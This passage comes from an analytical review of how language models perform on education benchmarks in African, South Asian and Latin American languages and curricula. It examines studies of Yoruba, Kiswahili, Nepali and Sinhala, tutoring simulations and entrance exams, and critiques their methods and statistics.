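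Claude Opus 5 judged every answer, including its own. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the use of models as judges in languages other than English, warns against relying on a single judge and notes that models tend to favour their own output. The risk may be greater in Yoruba. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's ratings of tutoring answers with those of native speakers in ten African languages, and Yoruba and Zulu were among those with the larger discrepancies. Any distortion of these results is probably small, because a judge needs little Yoruba to check a number, and accuracy on Yoruba questions rose by only 1.9 points when the models answered in English.

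### The same test across Africa

The researchers also wrote 118 to 125 English questions about each of the 54 African countries and gave them to Claude Opus 5. It answered 95.8% of the culture questions and 97.7% of the politics questions correctly, but only 26.0% of the statistics questions. The statistics came from World Bank and health-survey databases covering the whole continent, so the low Nigerian score is not limited to one report. Overall accuracy ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%.

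The 26% does not by itself measure the knowledge effect, because there was no matching set for a rich country. Models are also bad at local numbers in rich countries. The researchers cite LocalBench, a test about counties in the United States, on which models reached 56.8% on narrative questions and less than 15.5% on numerical ones. *ListQA* (2026), which tests how well models recall lists of facts from Wikipedia, provides better evidence that geography matters within one kind of question. Models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content, though 78% of the test is about North America.

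The scores on culture and politics may be more relevant to a teacher. Few pupils need the latest fertility rate, but primary social studies routinely covers capitals, leaders and landmarks. Claude Opus 5 identified nearly all of these correctly when asked in English.

### Everyday culture

Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, reached the opposite conclusion about which limit is larger. They hired native speakers in 12 African countries to write roughly 7,500 questions on local culture, each tied to a photograph, in English and in one of 15 African languages. With four answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.7% in English and 76.3% in the African languages. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3n, a small open-weight model, fell from 55.2% to 41.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 fell from 49.8% to 31.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

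Tonja and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost on cultural questions when moving from English to an African language. They compared these losses with the same models' losses on AfriXNLI, an inference test that requires language skill but no local knowledge. Accuracy fell by 2 to 20 points on the cultural questions and by 13 to 47 points on AfriXNLI, and they concluded that language was the main limitation. But the drop on the cultural questions does not show how much cultural knowledge the models lack in English, and the study had no matched questions about a richer country.

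The closest substitute is each model's English score on the general questions of AfriMMLU. Compared with that score, Gemini scored 15 points lower on the African culture questions and Qwen 24 points lower. Both drops are larger than what the models lost by switching language. Gemma scored 7 points lower, about half its language loss. These comparisons are rough because the cultural questions also require a model to interpret a photograph.

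Both studies can still be right about their own material. Suppose a model keeps 55% of its correct answers when the questions are asked in Yoruba instead of English. If it knows 90% of the facts in English, weak Yoruba lowers its score by about 40 points and missing knowledge by only 10. If it knows 20%, weak Yoruba lowers its score by 9 points and missing knowledge by 80. *NaijaFacts* explains the disagreement this way, arguing that the web covers everyday culture well but not official statistics.

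The argument needs some qualification, because Gemini scored only about 38% on the cultural questions, in either language, once the four answer options were removed. Models may recognize famous landmarks but be unable to identify what is happening in a photograph of a Ghanaian market. The results also depend on which models are tested. Most of those in Afri-MCQA were small open-weight models, which lost far more accuracy from the change of language than Gemini did. In NaijaFacts, too, the three strongest models lost a smaller share of their English accuracy in Yoruba than any of the others, large or small.

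Weak language skills can also hide local knowledge. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages, including Nepali, Telugu and Bengali but none from sub-Saharan Africa. They measured how much worse the models did in each language than in English, in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), adjusting for question difficulty. In Telugu and Nepali the average gap was 1.22 on culturally neutral questions but only 0.27 on questions about the local culture. They infer that models can access local facts better in the local language, but that their poor command of the language usually hides this advantage.

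The NaijaFacts averages show a similar pattern when converted to log-odds. Asking in Yoruba lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.98 on UK and US questions and by 0.69 on Nigerian ones. So a local advantage may exist in NaijaFacts too, even though accuracy is lowest on Yoruba questions about Nigeria. But the scores are so close to zero that a few more or fewer correct answers could remove this advantage.

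### Examination questions

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to school content. It collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries and used GPT-5.5 to translate them into English. On region-specific questions, the four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models scored higher in English. Translating a pupil's question into English could therefore make a small model more accurate and a large one less accurate, although translation errors would also lower the English scores.

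Romanou and colleagues looked for knowledge that models lack altogether by identifying regional questions that 23 models, taken together, answered no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of all regional questions, 15.2% of those for Kenya, 25.3% for Ethiopia, 30.0% for Nigeria and 34.2% for Ghana. They warn against using the benchmark to compare what models know about different countries, because each country's questions come from different examinations.

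Wrong answers to some of these questions may not reflect missing knowledge. The models did significantly worse than chance on about half of the Nigerian and Ghanaian questions, which means they tended to agree on a wrong option. A common misconception would produce that result, but so would an error in the answer key. Language and linguistics is also the largest subject in the benchmark. A model could fail a question on Twi grammar in Twi because its Twi is weak, and fail it again in English because the translation removed the point of the question.

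## Teaching tasks in pupils' own languages

A model may answer examination questions well and still teach badly. Someone teaching six-year-olds in Kenya to read Kiswahili (Swahili) has to know which sounds the letters stand for and which of them the class has already covered. A maths teacher has to work out from a wrong answer what the pupil misunderstood, then offer a hint that doesn't give the answer away. Few tests measure these skills in languages other than English. *AFRILANGTUTOR*, a project that fine-tuned models to teach ten African languages, found no test of language learning to evaluate them with.

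### What a reading teacher has to know

Children learning to read practise on decodable texts, which use only the letter-sounds their class has covered. A child who knows m, a, k and t can read the Kiswahili words *mama* and *kata* ("cut") but not *fedha* ("money"). Such texts are scarce in Kiswahili, and a language model could write more if it knew enough about the language. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues at Fab AI, which publishes benchmarks of AI for education, tested whether models know enough.

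The researchers built the questions from teaching materials. Those for Kiswahili came from eleven documents, including Kenyan curriculum designs, pupils' books, teachers' guides and two grammars for learners of the language. A language model listed the facts about Kiswahili in each document, each with a quoted example and the grade in which it first appears. The model then merged duplicates, wrote several candidate questions about each fact and flagged any that gave away their own answers. Ten models from four companies answered the candidates, and a program chose the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. After experts reviewed these, 135 questions on Kiswahili and 137 on English remained. The English questions came from British materials.

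One sample question is how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for in *fedha*. They stand for a single sound, much like the "th" in "this", which the Kenyan curriculum introduces in Grade 1. Another, from Grade 3, is what the Swahili term is for the negated form of a verb (*ukanusho*). The benchmark gives both questions the same weight, but a tool that got the first wrong might put *fedha* in a practice text before the class had learned "dh". A tool that got the second wrong could still write good practice sentences, though it would be less help to a teacher planning a grammar lesson.

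The test covered 121 models in Kiswahili and 119 in English. The strongest models in each language scored above 90%, and GPT-5.4 reached 97.8% in Kiswahili. No teachers took the test, but the experts whom Lelièvre and colleagues consulted suggested that a trained Kiswahili teacher in lower primary would score roughly 80% to 90%.

Small models did much worse, especially in Kiswahili. Qwen3.5 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili. Gemma-4 E2B, a smaller model from Google, scored 73.0% and 40.7%. With 135 questions, the margin of error on Qwen's Kiswahili score is about 8 points either way, far less than the 40-point gap between its two scores.

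### Models that fit on cheap hardware

A school with little money or a poor internet connection may have to run a small model on its own devices, whose memory limits the model's size. Developers usually compress models for phones to 4 bits per parameter, so the 9 billion parameters of Qwen3.5 9B take up 4.5 GB. Lelièvre and colleagues add a quarter for working memory, for a total of about 5.6 GB, and assume that a model can use at most half of a phone's memory. Under these assumptions, Qwen3.5 9B needs a tablet or an expensive phone with about 12 GB of memory, and an entry-level Android phone with 4 GB can hold a model of at most 3.2 billion parameters.

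| Where the model can run | Device memory | Largest model (billion parameters) | Mean score, English (%) | Mean score, Kiswahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or tablet | 4 to 12 GB | 3.2 to 9.6 | 47 | 24 |
| Workstation with a high-end graphics card | 32 GB | 21.8 | 61 | 41 |
| Data centre | no limit | no limit | 91 | 79 |

Only eleven models fell into the phone and tablet group and four into the workstation group, so these averages are rough. Lelièvre and colleagues estimated memory requirements without running any model on such devices. They tested nearly all the models uncompressed, and the compressed versions that would fit on a phone would probably score lower.

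A somewhat better device could run a more accurate model. *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for language tutors that run on home computers, found new laptops with 16 GB of memory for about $227. If a model can use half of that memory, Gemma-4 12B would just fit. It still got about a third of the questions wrong in Kiswahili (it scored 65.7%), and it would probably run slowly without a graphics card.

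Schools with a reliable connection can use models in a data centre, but the cheap ones have a similar weakness. Qwen3.7 Flash, the best model costing no more than $0.10 per million tokens, scored 96.4% in English but 69.6% in Kiswahili. A developer who tested it only in English would have little reason to pay for a better model.

Developers are already building tutors that work offline. *Arapai* (2026) describes one and reports that compressed models with fewer than 3 billion parameters can explain curriculum material on ordinary processors. Such a model may do this adequately in English but have learned very little about how Kiswahili works.

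### Whether the two scores are comparable

Lelièvre and colleagues used English for all the questions, including those about Kiswahili, so that a wrong answer would reflect missing knowledge of the language rather than trouble reading the question. But a tutor that talks to Kenyan pupils has to work in Kiswahili, which is harder, so they treat the scores as upper bounds. The questions also test only whether a model knows a rule. A model may know that "dh" is one sound and still use *fedha* before pupils can decode it. Fab AI is developing two more tests, which measure whether models can spot words that a child cannot yet decode and whether they can write decodable text.

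NileAGI, a group that works on models for local use, tested models in Swahili. Its *NILEAGI-SUB* test has 2,569 multiple-choice questions from the Swahili-language subject in primary and secondary school. Eight open models of 2 to 5 billion parameters scored between 27.8% and 54.8%, where guessing would give about 22%. Within this narrow range of sizes, a model's size did not predict its score well. Qwen3.5-4B scored 35.4%, while a version of it with further training on African languages scored 50.3%, although the two received differently worded prompts. The results confirm that small models know little of what Swahili lessons teach, but the test has no English counterpart, so it cannot show how much of this weakness is specific to Swahili.

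How Lelièvre and colleagues selected questions affects the gap between the two languages. They removed every question that all ten panel models answered correctly, since these cannot distinguish between models. That cut 217 of the 377 English candidates but only 85 of the 307 Kiswahili ones. The English test therefore comes from roughly the hardest two-fifths of its pool, and the Kiswahili test from the hardest seven-tenths.

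We can estimate the gap without this step by assuming that every model would have answered the removed questions correctly, and that the other discarded questions were like those kept. The average gap would then fall from 12 points to 11 for data-centre models, but grow from 20 to 26 for workstation models and from 23 to 32 for phone and tablet models. The first assumption is generous to the smallest models, some of which are weaker than any model on the panel. However, their gap would still be at least as large as the reported one if they could answer about 70% of the removed questions in each language.

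Restoring the easy questions would instead narrow the gap between English and Kiswahili for Qwen3.5 9B, from 40 points to about 31. Its English score has little room to rise, so its Kiswahili score would rise more. Leaving out the easy questions therefore probably understated the gap for a typical small model and overstated it for the best one.

Lelièvre and colleagues also conclude that the gap widens as models shrink. It does in percentage points, from 12 to 20 and then 23, but the best models are so close to 100% in English that their gap cannot be large. In log-odds, the three gaps are about 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, with no clear trend. A school will care more about the percentage points, because they determine how many wrong answers its pupils see. But the averages are weaker evidence than they seem that small models are disproportionately bad at Kiswahili.

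Gaps in the answer key could also lower the Kiswahili scores, because the marking accepts only listed answers. The second Kiswahili reviewer's edits mostly added correct answers that the question-writing model had missed. GPT-5.4 got all but three of the questions right, so few can have an unusable key, but a weaker model could still lose marks by choosing a correct but unlisted word.

A harder problem is that nobody knows whether the two pools were equally difficult to begin with. The English candidates may have been easier for the panel because models are better at English, or because the British materials led to simpler questions. Fab AI could give each test to teachers in the country it was written for. If Kenyan and British teachers scored about the same, the gap between the models' scores would be much easier to interpret. Translating the questions would not help, because a question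 about "dh" in *fedha* has no English equivalent.

### Diagnosing mistakes and tutoring

Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, tested models on four tasks closer to a teacher's daily work. They used English and eight other languages: Mandarin, Hindi, Arabic, German, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. An earlier version of the study, without Mandarin and German, gives these scores for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, with instructions in English:

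| Language | Identifying misconceptions (%) | Choosing feedback (%) | Tutoring score (%) | Grading translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6 | 53.4 | 94.7 | not tested |
| Arabic | 95.9 | 49.6 | 91.4 | 98.6 |
| Ukrainian | 95.7 | 50.3 | 91.2 | 98.0 |
| Hindi | 94.5 | 48.7 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| Farsi | 94.8 | 50.2 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
| Telugu | 95.2 | 45.2 | 50.1 | 77.2 |
| Czech | 96.9 | 49.9 | 43.8 | 98.7 |

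In the misconception task, the model is given a maths question, a pupil's wrong answer and four possible explanations. In one example, a pupil gives 4 as the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4. The correct explanation is that the pupil confuses factors with multiples, while the other three are about word problems, rounding and expanding brackets. Gupta and colleagues drew the wrong explanations at random from other questions, so a model can often find the correct one by matching the topic alone. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model could diagnose a real pupil's misconception.

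Choosing feedback was harder, even in English. The model has to pick the comment written for the pupil's wrong answer from a set of four, one for each possible answer. Models often picked the comment for the correct answer instead, reasoning that it would tell the pupil the most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.0% in English, below the 25% expected from guessing. These errors reflect a difference over what good feedback is, and have little to do with language.

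Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. In one example, six pencils cost £1.50 and the pupil says that three cost 25p. According to the key, the right comment is that the pupil halved £1.50 incorrectly. But 25p is the price of one pencil, and another of the four comments says so. Such errors would lower the scores in all languages, so they matter less for comparing languages.

In the tutoring task, one model plays the teacher and a weaker model plays a pupil who has solved a problem wrongly. Only the teacher is given the right answer. The teacher's score is the harmonic mean of how often the pupil reaches that answer and how often the pupil does so without the teacher revealing it first. When GPT-4o taught in Telugu, the pupil reached the answer in 77.5% of conversations, but GPT-4o had revealed it first in 40.5% of all conversations. The pupil therefore reached it without being told in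 37.0%, which gives a score of 50.1. In English, GPT-4o revealed the answer in only 2.5% of conversations.

An explanation based on poor countries' languages does not easily account for why GPT-4o tutored worse in Czech, the language of a high-income country, than in Telugu. Gupta and colleagues found that the Czech conversations kept switching between formal and informal speech, and they suspect that the web contains little of the language Czech teachers use in class. The model that played the pupil may also have lowered the scores. All six tutors were tested with the same pupil model, and five of them had their two lowest scores in Czech and Telugu. The sixth, Claude, gave away most answers in every language. If the pupil model handles Czech and Telugu badly, even an excellent tutor will score poorly in those languages.

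The translation task used sentences from the language-learning app Duolingo. The researchers replaced one word of each translation with a random one, so that "a kind of tomato" became "a kind of apple" in the Arabic version. The model had to give the altered sentence a lower mark than the original translation. Random marking would succeed about 40% of the time. In Telugu, GPT-4o succeeded 77.2% of the time, but Llama 3.1 405B succeeded only 33.7% of the time, because giving both sentences the same mark counted as a failure. Real learners make subtler mistakes than random word swaps, so even GPT-4o's score probably overstates how well it would mark their work.

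The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of language. In Telugu tutoring, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 58.9% and Mistral Large 2.9%. The published version of the study, *Are Large Language Models for Education Reliable Across Languages?* (2025), concludes that at least some models roughly maintain their performance in every language. The tutoring scores for Telugu and Czech fit that conclusion badly, but the other GPT-4o scores mostly support it. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

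The models' weaker performance outside English may come partly from the translations. Gupta and colleagues translated the maths questions and feedback by machine, checked some of the translations by hand, and found those harder to follow than the originals. They caution that the gaps between English and other languages cannot be firmly attributed to the models. Comparisons between models in the same language are more reliable, since all the models received the same translations.

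They also compared instructions in English with instructions in the pupil's language, leaving the pupil's work unchanged. English instructions gave a higher average, 71.6% against 66.2%. With Telugu instructions, Mistral Large's accuracy on misconceptions fell from 89.7% to 35.5%. Several models, however, graded translations better with instructions in the pupil's language. Gemini, for example, improved from 51.9% to 82.1% in Telugu. A developer can easily try both, because pupils never see these instructions.

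### The language of hints

The language of hints is a separate question, because pupils see them. Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Simulating LLM-to-LLM Tutoring for Multilingual Math Feedback*, using simulated pupils in 11 languages and 250 school maths problems that human translators had translated into each language. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Aya 8B, played the pupils. When a pupil got a problem wrong, a tutor model (Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters or Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) received the wrong solution and the correct answer, and wrote a hint. The pupil then tried again. The researchers tested 352 combinations of tutor, pupil, language of the pupil's instructions and method of producing the hint.

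They measured the gain as a percentage of the pupil's original score. These are the average gains with the larger tutor in the four lower-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai:

| Hint | Mistral, own-language instructions (%) | Aya, own-language instructions (%) | Mistral, English instructions (%) | Aya, English instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 12.1 | 27.6 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
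| In English, then machine-translated | 6.6 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 15.1 |
| In the pupil's language, tutor instructed in English | 5.6 | 17.4 | 43.1 | 13.4 |
| In the pupil's language, tutor instructed in that language | 14.9 | 20.5 | 8.8 | 15.7 |

English hints gave the largest gain in three of the four columns, although the paper's introduction says that hints in the pupil's own language gave the highest gains. The summary also stresses the benefit of own-language hints, but the list of findings later recommends English hints in general. In the seven better-resourced languages, the type of hint made little difference, with average gains between about 6.5% and 8.5%.

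Aya's gain fell from 27.6% with English hints to 16.9% when the same hints were translated into its own language. Translating the hints back into English showed good quality in every language except Telugu, so mistranslation probably explains only part of the drop. The more likely reason is that Aya reads English better than Bengali or Swahili, in which case the drop would come from the pupil model rather than the tutor.

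The gains look larger than they are because they are relative. A pupil that solves 10 of the 250 problems at first and 14 after hints has gained 40%. One that goes from 150 to 165 has gained only 10%, even though it improved by 15 problems and the first pupil improved by four. The large gains in lower-resource languages may therefore partly reflect low starting scores. Averaging across languages adds to the problem because a single language in which the pupil began near zero can dominate the average.

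### What a simulated pupil cannot show

A model that plays a Kenyan pupil was trained on far more English than Swahili, while a real seven-year-old in a Kenyan village may speak fluent Swahili and know only a few words of English. The finding that English hints work better therefore doesn't show what that child needs. Lelièvre and colleagues cite evidence from low- and middle-income countries that teaching children in their mother tongue greatly benefits early literacy, and a simulation between two language models is no reason to doubt that evidence.

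The simulated pupils did not learn anything, either. Their parameters stayed the same, and they improved by trying the same problem again with a hint in the prompt. Neither simulation tested whether a hint also helps with later problems, as teachers hope it will. Gupta and colleagues also told their simulated pupil to keep its wrong solution until it saw a strong reason to change. A child might instead agree with the tutor at once to end the conversation, or stop answering.

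The simulated pupils also make different mistakes from real ones. A small model may get a Telugu problem wrong because it cannot read Telugu, whereas a child who speaks Telugu may have understood the problem but forgotten to carry a digit. Tonga and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated pupils cannot represent the range of real misconceptions. They also count a hint as helpful only if the whole solution becomes correct, so a hint that fixes the first of two errors counts as a failure.

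Simulations are better for finding faults in the tutor, since a tutor that gives answers away to a simulated pupil may well do the same with a child. Tonga and colleagues had their smaller and larger tutors write hints for Aya in the four lower-resource languages, with instructions in those languages. The answer appeared in 8.3% of the smaller tutor's hints and 1.6% of the larger tutor's.

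## Fit with national curricula and local examples

Curriculum alignment is how closely a model's answers match what a national syllabus teaches, at the right grade and in the syllabus's terms. To be useful to a class in Nepal, for example, an AI tutor has to calculate simple interest correctly and also explain it using the textbook's terms and method, at a level that suits the pupils' age, with an example they recognise, such as a loan in Nepalese rupees.

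These requirements involve different kinds of domain shift. Changing dollars to rupees alters the input but not the arithmetic, so it is covariate shift. Terms, methods and grade levels can cause concept shift, because a lesson that is right for grade 5 in one country may be wrong for grade 5 in another. Some syllabuses also specify exactly what pupils must do with the content. In New South Wales, according to *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), the senior syllabus lists what pupils "learn about" separately from what they "learn to" do with it, using verbs such as "explain" and "evaluate". If a model explains a topic that the syllabus requires pupils to evaluate, pupils who follow its answer could lose marks even though the content is right.

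### Seven criteria in Nepal

Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, took science and mathematics questions for grades 5 to 10 from textbooks approved by Nepal's government and gave them to four models. People who knew the Nepali curriculum then passed or failed each answer on seven criteria. These are the percentages of passes:

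| Criterion | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question asked | 97.7 | 99.7 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Correct facts | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Correct solution | 98.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| Clear for the grade | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 77.5 |
| Relevant to Nepal | 97.8 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| Holds interest | 99.1 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| No harmful content | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
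| Overall | 97.6 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 90.8 |

The models rarely got the content wrong, but each scored lowest on clarity. Acharya and colleagues describe answers that skipped logical steps or used university vocabulary for grade 5 ideas. The criteria did not include whether a model used the textbook's method, so a correct solution that used an unfamiliar one could pass.

The overall score makes the answers look better than they were. It averages seven criteria equally, including one that no model ever failed, but a pupil needs an answer that passes all seven. Based on the scores for each criterion, between 9% and 17% of GPT-4o's answers failed at least one, depending on how much the failures overlapped. For Kimi K2, the range is 22% to 64%.

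Acharya and colleagues conclude that models often do worse on material for younger pupils. This was true in mathematics, where the score across all models and criteria rose from 89.9% in grade 5, the lowest for any subject and grade, to 96.5% by grade 9. But science scores followed no such trend and were highest in grade 6 (99.0%) and lowest in grade 7 (95.0%).

Only 61.3% of Kimi K2's grade 5 mathematics answers passed on relevance. According to the paper, the rest used "alienating or confusing cultural references". The marking rule does not support that description, because generic examples failed as well as Western ones. An explanation about sharing twelve apples among three children would fail, though it would not confuse students in Kathmandu. The figure is also imprecise. The paper does not report how many questions it used, but 31 is the smallest number of answers that could produce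 this score (19 passes). With 31 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 76%.

Some questions also included local details, which made it easy for the model to give a relevant answer. One was to explain photosynthesis using plants from the Terai, Nepal's southern plains, and another gave the loan in rupees. A pupil who types a question without such details may get fewer local examples than these scores suggest.

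The results are reasonable evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 knew this science and mathematics, and that a teacher needed to check their explanations. They are weak evidence that differences between Nepal and the training data caused the problems, because the study did not test the models on another country's syllabus with an equally strict rule about local examples. All four models are also well out of date, and Acharya and colleagues leave a Nepali-language version to future work.

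### Explaining to younger pupils

Some models also have trouble with questions for young learners when the syllabus is American. *EduAdapt* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) used a language model to write nearly 48,000 science questions and answers from Wikipedia, matched to each grade under standards used in the United States. The smallest models tested did much worse on multiple-choice questions for young children than on those for older students. SmolLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 37.4% correctly for grades 1 and 2 and 73.0% for grades 9 to 12. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored about 86% at both levels, and Qwen2.5 7B did better on the questions for the youngest pupils.

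A model that can choose the right option may still be unable to explain it to a six-year-old. Naeem and colleagues found that even the larger models struggled to write suitable answers for grades 1 to 5. The training text may be part of the reason, as only about 14% of the Wikipedia passages they classified were suitable for those grades. A shortage of text for young children would affect tutoring in Ohio as well as in Nepal.

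Models are also poor at estimating what learners find difficult. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports on a study by Li and colleagues in which the combined estimates of the 14 best models correlated with human difficulty ratings at only about 0.66. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the United States medical licensing exam, most models easily answered the questions that people failed most often.

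### Sri Lankan examinations

Local history and literature are a harder test of alignment than school science. Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025), in *SinhalaMMLU*, collected 7,044 multiple-choice questions in Sinhala, mostly from national and provincial examinations in Sri Lanka. The questions cover 30 subjects in grades 6 to 13, and none is a translation. Of the 26 models tested, most of the open-weight ones scored little better than guessing. These are the results for the two best models and the best open-weight one:

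| Subject group | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen2.5 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 77.6 | 71.3 | 45.9 |
| Business | 73.1 | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Humanities | 66.2 | 62.0 | 39.8 |
| Sinhala language and literature | 62.4 | 51.3 | 38.9 |
| Science | 61.4 | 60.6 | 45.6 |
| Other, such as agriculture | 65.6 | 61.4 | 38.9 |
| All questions | 67.7 | 63.0 | 41.2 |

Pramodya and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with subjects rooted in Sri Lankan culture, such as the humanities. The table supports this only partly, since the two leading models, Claude and GPT-4o, did slightly worse in science than in the humanities. Their science scores fell only in the last two grades. Claude's dropped from about 79% in grades 6 to 11 to 47% in grades 12 and 13, and GPT-4o's were almost the same. Physics and chemistry at that level often need calculation, but the researchers took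 the first thing these two models wrote as the answer, so the models couldn't write out their working first. Current models that reason before answering would probably do much better.

The humanities average combines high scores on Buddhism, Christianity and Islam, where many questions test widely known facts, with lower scores on history, drama and the Sinhala language. The researchers picked out 1,608 questions that require knowledge of Sri Lankan culture or of Sinhala vocabulary and literature. One asks which ancient inscription contained the rules for internal trade. Another asks what the phrase *aluhan wadima* means in the traditional language of the threshing floor.

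Claude scored 39.4% and GPT-4o 39.1% on these cultural questions. Pramodya and colleagues compare these figures with each model's score on the whole test, but the whole test includes the cultural questions, so the comparison understates the difference. Subtracting them gives about 76% for Claude and about 70% for GPT-4o on the remaining questions. Guessing alone would give 20% to 25%, so the models probably answered only about a fifth of the cultural questions correctly without guessing.

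The difference probably comes more from missing local knowledge than from weak Sinhala, because the same two models could answer most of the science questions for grades 6 to 11 in Sinhala. However, some of the cultural questions test rare Sinhala words. The researchers also did not test Sri Lankan pupils, who may find the cultural questions harder than the others too.

Question format accounts for some of the other differences. Questions for grades 12 and 13 usually have five options, while those for grades 9 to 11 have four. When the researchers removed one wrong option from the five-option questions, Claude's score rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, recovering more than half of the drop between the two levels. Comparisons between countries also need to account for differences in examination format.

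*SinhalaMMLU* also shows that a model can get the content right without using the syllabus's terms. The Sinhala word for plasmolysis (the shrinking of a plant cell's contents as it loses water) is *plāsmacchēdanaya* in Sri Lankan schools. A translated version of an American test used *plāsmolisis*, a copy of the English word. Two people who had studied biology in Sinhala rated 100 translated science questions at 71 out of 100 for how natural the language sounded, and 100 original ones at 97. A tutor that translates its explanations from English could easily make the same mistake, and a pupil might not find the word in the textbook. *PustakAI* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with textbook questions in India, because they depend on the curriculum's phrasing.

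In Vietnam, *A Pilot Study on the Impact of LLMs on Virtual Tutoring* used 540 yes/no questions to examine whether models could tutor rural pupils, who cannot get good tutoring, for university entrance exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It reports both opportunities and challenges in its early results. The design can reveal little about curriculum alignment, because a model that guesses gets half the answers right and these three subjects have much the same content everywhere. If the questions were evenly divided, each subject had 180, so each subject's score has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points either way.

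### What the Pedagogy Benchmark measures

Exams for pupils do not measure a model's knowledge of teaching. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) used exams for teachers instead. Their Pedagogy Benchmark, which predates the same group's Kiswahili test, has 920 multiple-choice questions on general teaching and 223 on special educational needs. In one question, the model must choose the preschool child who shows they can describe natural objects. The correct answer is Soledad, who rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly". The other options include a boy who draws stones and a girl who collects leaves.

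The questions come from examinations that Chile's education ministry set between 2017 and 2023 to help decide teachers' career progression. GPT-4o-mini translated them from Spanish into English, and an expert removed those that required knowledge of Chile. On the general questions, the 97 models tested scored between 28% (Llama 3.2 1B) and 89% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Gemma 3n E4B, which Google designed for phones and laptops, scored 64%.

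Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that Chilean teachers would score about 50%, but this is weak evidence that models know more than teachers. They had no results for individual questions, so they gave each question the average mark for the whole exam it came from. Those exams also test subject knowledge. The researchers had also dropped unclear questions, so teachers might do better on those that remained.

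The benchmark represents classrooms in low- and middle-income countries poorly. Chile is a high-income country, and the researchers removed the original language and local content, where domain shift would appear. They also discarded about a tenth of the questions after nearly all of 36 models failed them and an inspection found flaws, such as more than one defensible answer. Some of those questions may have been badly written, but others may have had several defensible answers because good teachers in different countries would choose differently.

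The researchers acknowledge that pedagogy is not universal. They also cannot say how far the test measures knowledge of teaching rather than general ability, and scores on the general and special-needs questions were highly correlated (0.94). The benchmark can help rule out models that know little about teaching in any country, but a high score does not show that a model can advise a teacher in Malawi who has sixty pupils and few textbooks.

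### Brazilian entrance exams

Language models do well on university entrance examinations from Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, which suggests that a country's income does not determine how well they handle its schoolwork. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from five of these examinations. The best model, OpenAI's o3 Pro, answered 94.6% correctly. On the 2024 national examination, all 20 models beat the average student in the humanities, natural sciences and languages.

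The models struggled with mathematics rather than with local content. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 62.7% in mathematics and 93.9% in history, geography, sociology and philosophy. Accuracy was lowest on the entrance examinations for two engineering institutes. The models with the best reasoning closed most of the gap between mathematics and the other subjects, and o3 reached 93.8% in mathematics.

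Some models' training data may have included the questions, since the exam papers are public and date back to 1981. Godoy therefore treats the scores as upper limits. Memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the scores, because o3 scored at least 94% in every area of the 2024 examination, which had had less time to spread online.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tested on both the Brazilian and the Sri Lankan questions. The fairest comparison uses the Sri Lankan questions for grades 12 and 13, which also come from a university entrance exam and usually have five options. GPT-4o scored 73.6% on the Brazilian test and 56.7% on these Sri Lankan questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.4% and 60.1%. Both models therefore scored 17 to 19 points lower on the Sri Lankan questions, although neither country is high-income. The comparison is imperfect because the subjects differ. The Sri Lankan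 test omits mathematics, the weakest subject on the Brazilian test, and gives more weight to religion and the arts.

The more likely explanation is the amount of relevant text. Brazil has more than 200 million people, its language is widely used online, and millions of its students prepare for these examinations every year. Guides, worked answers and past papers repeat the same history and literature. That coverage may not extend to daily life. Chile's national AI centre found that leading models could easily identify Buenos Aires but missed common regional foods and important local figures in Latin America, according to EdTech Hub's *How might low- and middle-income countries ensure embedded AI tech allows for*. A model could therefore pass a Brazilian history exam and still choose poor examples for a primary lesson in the Amazon.

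### Australian and New Zealand syllabuses

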